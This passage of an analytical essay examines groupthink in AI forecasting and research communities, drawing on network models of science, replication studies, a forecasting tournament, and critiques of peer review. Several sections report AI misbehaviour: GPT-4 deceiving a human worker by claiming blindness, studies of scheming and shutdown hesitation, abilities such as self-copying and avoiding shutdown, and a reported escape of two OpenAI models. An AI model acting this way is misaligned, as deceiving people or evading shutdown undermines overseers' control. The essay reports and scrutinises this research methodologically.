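The easiest remedy, which Clarke proposed, is for forecasters to publish their independent impressions alongside their final views and to name the people they defer to. This addresses cascades and double counting. Suppose five colleagues all publish a median date of 2031 for AGI because the most respected of them chose it. If they also published independent impressions of 2031, 2036, 2038, 2040 and 2045, readers would see that the group's own evidence pointed to about 2038 and that its members disagreed widely.

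Laboratory experiments on cascades suggest that listeners need to be told when a speaker is deferring to others. In these experiments, volunteers receive some private evidence, hear other people's answers and earn money if their own answer is correct. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman (2025) reports that such groups waste much of their evidence, largely as the theory predicts. Some volunteers trust their own evidence more than they should, which helps the people who answer after them. But volunteers fail to realise that late answers in a cascade add almost no new information. A forecaster who writes "I am mostly deferring to Greenblatt" lets readers know that the forecast adds almost nothing to Greenblatt's.

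In other experiments that Zollman reviews, a group's estimate drifted towards the first guesses of its best-connected members. Models suggest that a group of equally reliable people does best when everyone has about the same number of connections, but that when some people are more reliable, they should have more connections. The heavy deference to a few AI forecasters is therefore justified only as far as their forecasts are better.

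Having junior members speak first also helps against reputational lock-in, because they don't have to contradict a superior who has already spoken. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) models what happens when people want to be right but also want to act like their colleagues. Its main example is Ignaz Semmelweis, who in 1847 made student doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands. Deaths fell sharply from about 10%, but other doctors rejected the practice.

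In the model, a doctor adds a bonus k for each colleague who does the same as she does and subtracts k for each who does otherwise. Suppose she expects 97% of patients to survive if she washes her hands and 90% if she doesn't, none of her four colleagues wash theirs, and k is 0.01. The two choices are then worth

washing: 0.97 − 0.04 = 0.93, and not washing: 0.90 + 0.04 = 0.94.

A doctor who wants to conform may not wash her hands, even though she believes that washing saves lives, so her colleagues never see the results that might have persuaded them. In Weatherall and O'Connor's simulations, a wish to conform generally made communities less accurate and sometimes left them with a lasting false belief. They also describe an earlier model in which following the majority improved accuracy, because everyone began with fairly good evidence of their own. People should therefore form their own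 views before they pool them.

Having people speak in order from most junior to most senior is easy, but it works only if the juniors don't already know what their seniors think. In AI, the leading forecasters publish their timelines, so a new employee probably knows the boss's forecast before the first meeting. Written answers to questions that nobody senior has yet discussed would be more informative.

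Forecasters should also explain the theory behind their numbers. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulates an old dispute over whether burning releases a substance called phlogiston or takes up oxygen. Half of the simulated scientists could see that burnt material gained mass, which favoured the oxygen theory, and half could see only how much gas it absorbed. The second half went on favouring phlogiston when the scientists shared only what each theory predicted, but both halves came to favour oxygen when they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory.

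Similarly, two people might both predict AGI by 2032, one because of a trend in programming tests and the other because she expects a new kind of algorithm. If the trend slows, only the first forecast should change much, but a reader who knows only the dates can't tell which one that is. The simulated scientists reported their views honestly, but in a real group, announcing a favourite theory could also start a cascade.

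### Zollman's model: when communicating less helps

A group can also keep its members' beliefs independent by limiting communication. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) used a model from economics to show how this might help. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model using the example of doctors who choose between two drugs.

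The old drug works for 50% of patients. The new one works for 50.1%, but the doctors know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that the new drug is better and gives 1,000 patients whichever drug she thinks is better. She sees her own results and those of the doctors she is connected to, updates her belief by Bayes' rule and chooses again. If every doctor stops using the new drug, no more evidence about it arrives and the mistake becomes permanent.

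Because the new drug's advantage is only 0.1 percentage points, it will cure fewer than 500 of 1,000 patients about 46% of the time, and each such result makes it look like the worse drug. If ten doctors see every result, an unlucky run can persuade them all to abandon the drug at once. If they form a ring in which each hears from only two neighbours, bad results spread slowly and some doctors keep testing the drug until its results improve. Zollman found that the ring reached the truth more often but took longer to agree.

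Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with many different settings and found that the ring's advantage appears only when the problem is hard. With ten doctors, the advantage fell below two percentage points when the new drug worked for 51% of patients and disappeared at 52.5%, where only about 5% of results would be misleading. It also shrank as the group grew or as each doctor treated more patients per round. With 100 doctors and the original small difference between the drugs, the fully connected group chose correctly 99.12% of the time and the ring 100%. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group. At one round a week, that would be 38 years instead of about five months.

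Groups can avoid giving up on an option too early without ignoring good data. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest having some people keep testing an unpopular option, or requiring more data before anyone draws a conclusion, much as geneticists did when they turned to larger samples. In a related model, full communication works better than the ring network if people often test the option they currently think is worse.

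Experiments partly support Zollman. His review describes several in which volunteers searching for good solutions sometimes did better when they could see less of one another's work. But limiting communication slows agreement and can split a community into camps. *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026) cites a finding that complementary knowledge predicts a group's performance better than the shape of its network does. An AI forecasting group might therefore gain more from hiring an economist than from limiting communication among its programmers.

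Zollman's model fits AI research better than it fits AI timelines. In the model, evidence about a drug arrives only if someone prescribes it. Evidence about AI progress arrives regardless of what forecasters believe, because companies keep releasing models and METR keeps testing them. Research methods are more like the drugs, since a method produces no more results once everyone abandons it. For example, early successes with programs that followed explicit logical rules drew interest and money away from neural networks, the method behind today's models, for decades (Duede and Evans, 2024, *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*).

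### Close communities and replication

The best large study of how a research community's closeness relates to its accuracy comes from biomedicine. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) examined 51,292 published claims that a particular drug makes a particular human gene more or less active. It checked each claim against a huge set of automated experiments that nobody had filtered for publication. A claim counted as replicated if the experiments showed an effect in the same direction. The replication rate was 55.6%, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

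They then looked at 2,493 claims that had support from more than one paper and a consistent effect in the automated experiments. Some came from centralised communities, in which a few scientists had helped to write most of the papers. The odds of replication were 0.36 times as high for claims from the most centralised community as for claims from the least centralised one. For instance, if a claim from the least centralised community had an 80% chance of replicating, a similar claim from the most centralised one would have a 59% chance. A claim with many supporting papers from a centralised community was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper.

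Papers with overlapping authors agreed 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for papers by separate teams. Agreement among close colleagues was therefore less informative, as the formula for correlated errors would predict. *Detecting signal from science* (2020), which examined a related set of biological claims, also argues that a claim is more likely to hold up when independent communities support it.

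These results are correlations, and some communities may be centralised because their subject is difficult or obscure. No one can replicate a forecast of AGI in a laboratory, so the results apply more directly to the measurements behind such forecasts. If a second team with different methods and no shared staff confirmed METR's estimate of how fast AI is improving, that would be stronger evidence than several more papers by METR's usual collaborators.

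Danchev and colleagues acknowledge that independence has drawbacks, since teams that have worked together before are more productive and more likely to finish their projects. Duede and Evans describe a deeper difficulty. Scientists need shared methods and some knowledge of one another's work to trust a result at all, but this closeness makes their confirmations less independent. Even open data and code can make the problem worse if everyone adopts the same early software. In AI safety, a researcher hiring for a new team told Transformer that it was "just so much easier" to take on people he already knew. This saved him time checking applicants, but people hired this way are more likely to share his sources and assumptions.

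### Why months of debate changed few minds

Organised debate could in principle correct all three mechanisms, since it makes people give reasons and brings in people whom selection by belief keeps out. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested this, but four months of paid debate changed few minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives final median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, as 6% among domain experts and 1% among superforecasters. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

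Participants blamed the format for part of the failure. They argued mainly in written comments, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting his own reasoning by the time they came. One forecast about pandemics had taken him about 90 minutes. His dozen teammates were mostly anonymous, and he developed no connection with any of them. Another participant suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. About 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out.

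The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller, more intensive project. This was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median worried participant worked 31. The table gives each group's median answers, where an existential catastrophe means human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover.

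| Question | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI that outperforms humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work, by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

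Even the small movement in estimates had little to do with debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main obstacle. The groups started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried participants gave such arguments more weight and started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

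*Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) shows how a disagreement can last even when everyone shares all their data. In its model, people treat evidence as less reliable when it comes from someone whose beliefs are far from their own. A community can then split into two camps that no longer learn from each other. O'Connor and Weatherall compare this to the dispute among doctors over whether Lyme disease can persist after a short course of antibiotics. The adversarial collaboration fits the model only loosely, because its participants seem to have discounted a style of argument more than they discounted the people who used it.

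The institute also asked participants to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. Most were due to be resolved by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without human help and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted real demonstrations, while its absence would reassure the worried group. Yet by the institute's measure, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

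One reason for such small effects is that people cannot expect a question to move them in a direction they already know. The institute gives the example of a worried participant who puts the risk at 25% and finds a question with a 20% chance of a "yes". A "yes" would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. Her average future estimate is

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

If the average were anything else, she should already have changed her mind.

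The two groups' other cruxes were mostly different. The worried group's best questions were about alignment research, while the sceptics' best ones were about new lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. AI's short-term economic effects and its progress in many abilities, which take up much of the public debate, were not strong cruxes for either group. But both groups said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. That is sensible if the peers have new information, but nobody will change their mind if everyone waits for someone else to do it first.

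Most of the cruxes are still unresolved. The escape of two OpenAI models in July 2026 was the kind of real demonstration the sceptics had asked for. But breaking out of a test is different from a model copying itself and avoiding shutdown, so the incident alone doesn't settle the METR question.

Debate was therefore a poor way to produce agreement, and it took each participant between 25 and 100 hours. It was more useful for finding out what the two groups disagreed about. The sceptics and the worried group thought powerful AI about equally likely to arrive eventually, though before the project an observer might have assumed that the sceptics doubted it.

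### Peer review and the ape-language comparison

Peer review, in which other specialists check a paper before publication, is much better at catching errors shared by a research team than errors shared by a whole field. Scientific journals published hundreds of papers on the serotonin transporter gene and depression, presumably because most reviewers shared the researchers' assumption.

Many AI safety researchers avoid peer review because it is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. The quality of reviews is also a problem, since some overworked computer science reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. Researchers get quicker and often more detailed comments on LessWrong, but mostly from people in their own community.

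Critics from outside a field may notice what its own reviewers miss. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Scheming means an AI system secretly and strategically pursues goals its makers did not intend. Most papers reporting it came from a small, tight-knit group of researchers who expected AGI soon. As far as Summerfield and colleagues could tell, none of the main studies had yet passed formal peer review.

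An insider with better records corrected the research on sign language in apes. The field had started with impressive anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe, who learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Her trainers raised her like a child and recorded what struck them, without checking how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace began as an enthusiast and hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild apes. When he studied complete video recordings, he found that trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim's signs, and that Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a repetitive demand for an orange. Funders withdrew after Terrace published his results.

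Summerfield and colleagues found similar weaknesses in research on scheming. In one famous story, GPT-4 pretended to be blind to get a human worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Most retellings omit that a researcher had suggested the website where the worker was hired and had browsed it on the model's behalf. In another study, researchers told models to give wrong answers and the models did so, which might show only that models follow instructions.

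Summerfield and colleagues also complained that many studies lacked proper control conditions. If a model receives two conflicting instructions, one of which is to shut down, its hesitation seems sinister. Researchers could check whether it hesitates in the same way when the instructions conflict over which of two desserts to recommend. Summerfield and colleagues wanted better evidence because they took the danger seriously, and they did not claim that scheming was impossible or even unlikely in future models.

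A researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers welcomed the critique and agreed that measuring how often models misbehave requires good controls. But he argued that some of the studies aimed to disprove the claim that a model always behaves as intended, and that a single failure is enough to do that. He also defended describing models in terms of beliefs and goals, since the characters they play can have both. He thought the early ape research might deserve more credit than it got.

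This exchange went better than the debate between forecasters, probably because it concerned methods. Researchers can add a control condition without changing their minds about the future of humanity. But the critics worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, whose staff belong to the wider insider community, so they knew the research well enough to find specific faults.

### Funders and dissenting staff

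More varied funding would help against selection by belief and lock-in, because a researcher who lost one donor by changing her mind could turn to another. Transformer describes how a few funders and companies can shape what people study. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, attributed the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) to Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. Two academics who study the subject wrote that students need advisers and funders need people to fund.

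The evidence that varied funding improves accuracy is indirect and rests mostly on findings about independent teams, such as those of Danchev and colleagues. New donors may also bring problems. US government agencies have shown limited interest in alignment research, and rich employees of AI companies have a stake in what the research concludes. A dominant funder can reduce the harm from its dominance by paying its critics. Open Philanthropy funded the adversarial collaboration, half of whose members were sceptics, although its staff helped choose the worried half.

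Legal protection for employees can reduce lock-in inside companies. The former OpenAI employee who described the company's review of publications to Transformer would speak only anonymously, for fear of retaliation. Since January 2026, a California law has protected certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. Such laws do less for an employee who thinks AGI is much further off than the chief executive says, because expressing that opinion isn't reporting a danger.

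A law also cannot remove social pressure, such as the loyalty that kept network engineers quiet about UUNET's growth claim. Regular anonymous staff surveys would reach such employees and cost little, although a company might dislike the answers.

### Evaluators and auditors

All these remedies depend on what people inside the group know or choose to say. Independent measurement can test a belief that everyone in the group shares. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) illustrates the need for it with 2,301 simulations of scientists who build theories of an artificial world. The simulated scientists judged their theories by the data they had collected, while the researchers could also check those theories against the whole artificial world. The scientists consistently overrated their theories. When they preferred to copy the theories that looked most successful, they discarded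 bad ideas efficiently but explored less, and the gap between apparent and real success widened.

Evaluators such as METR provide some of this outside data for AI. For example, Kokotajlo and Tadepalli could both argue from specific details in METR's report on Anthropic. But METR has close ties to the labs and to the field's main funder, so it is better placed to correct a company's exaggeration than to correct an assumption the whole community shares.

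Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own safety rules, and an evaluator can measure what a model can do, but neither can directly check a forecast that AGI will arrive by 2030.

Outsiders with access to a company's internal records can test its forecasts indirectly by checking the forecasts' assumptions about the present. Suppose a forecast assumes that AI already makes the company's researchers five times as productive. If the outsiders found that the real figure was 1.3, the forecast would lose much of its support. An audit of UUNET's traffic records could have settled in weeks what Odlyzko had to estimate from scattered public data.

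Companies usually choose and pay their auditors, who may then hesitate to displease them. WorldCom, which owned UUNET, had a well-known outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, but WorldCom's internal audit team uncovered the company's accounting fraud in 2002. Each additional person with access to an unreleased model could also leak its secrets. AI auditors would be more useful for judging forecasts if they published some of their measurements as well as whether a company had passed.

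### What outsiders may not know, and the price of delay

The main objection to outside correction is that outsiders may know less. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the domain experts did. The whole medical profession scrutinized Semmelweis's case for handwashing, and women died because his critics were confident he was wrong. Under the old practice, the doctors' clinic in Vienna had 60 or 70 more deaths per 1,000 births than the midwives' clinic next door.

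Outsiders are most useful where they have knowledge the group lacks. An experimental psychologist can judge whether a study of scheming by AI models has a proper control condition, and an economist can judge how fast companies adopt new tools. Neither has any special ability to predict the next model's test scores. A group that treated every outside opinion as a correction would be deferring to outsiders instead of to its own members.

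Delay also costs more when a technology moves fast. By an estimate that Summerfield and colleagues cite, the length of task that AI can complete on its own doubles every seven months. During a three-month review it would grow by

2^(3/7) − 1 ≈ 35%.

A paper about the best current model could therefore be out of date before it appeared. A three-month delay might be far too long for a warning about an immediate danger, but it matters little for a claim about whether a whole line of research is sound, which may guide policy for years.

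Researchers can avoid much of the delay by publishing at once and inviting review afterwards. But a correction then has to reach people who have already heard the original claim. Zollman's review describes a model in which only people who have already accepted a false idea accept and spread its retraction, so the retraction reaches fewer people than the idea did. Many people who heard that GPT-4 had tricked a worker into solving its puzzle have probably never heard how much help it had.
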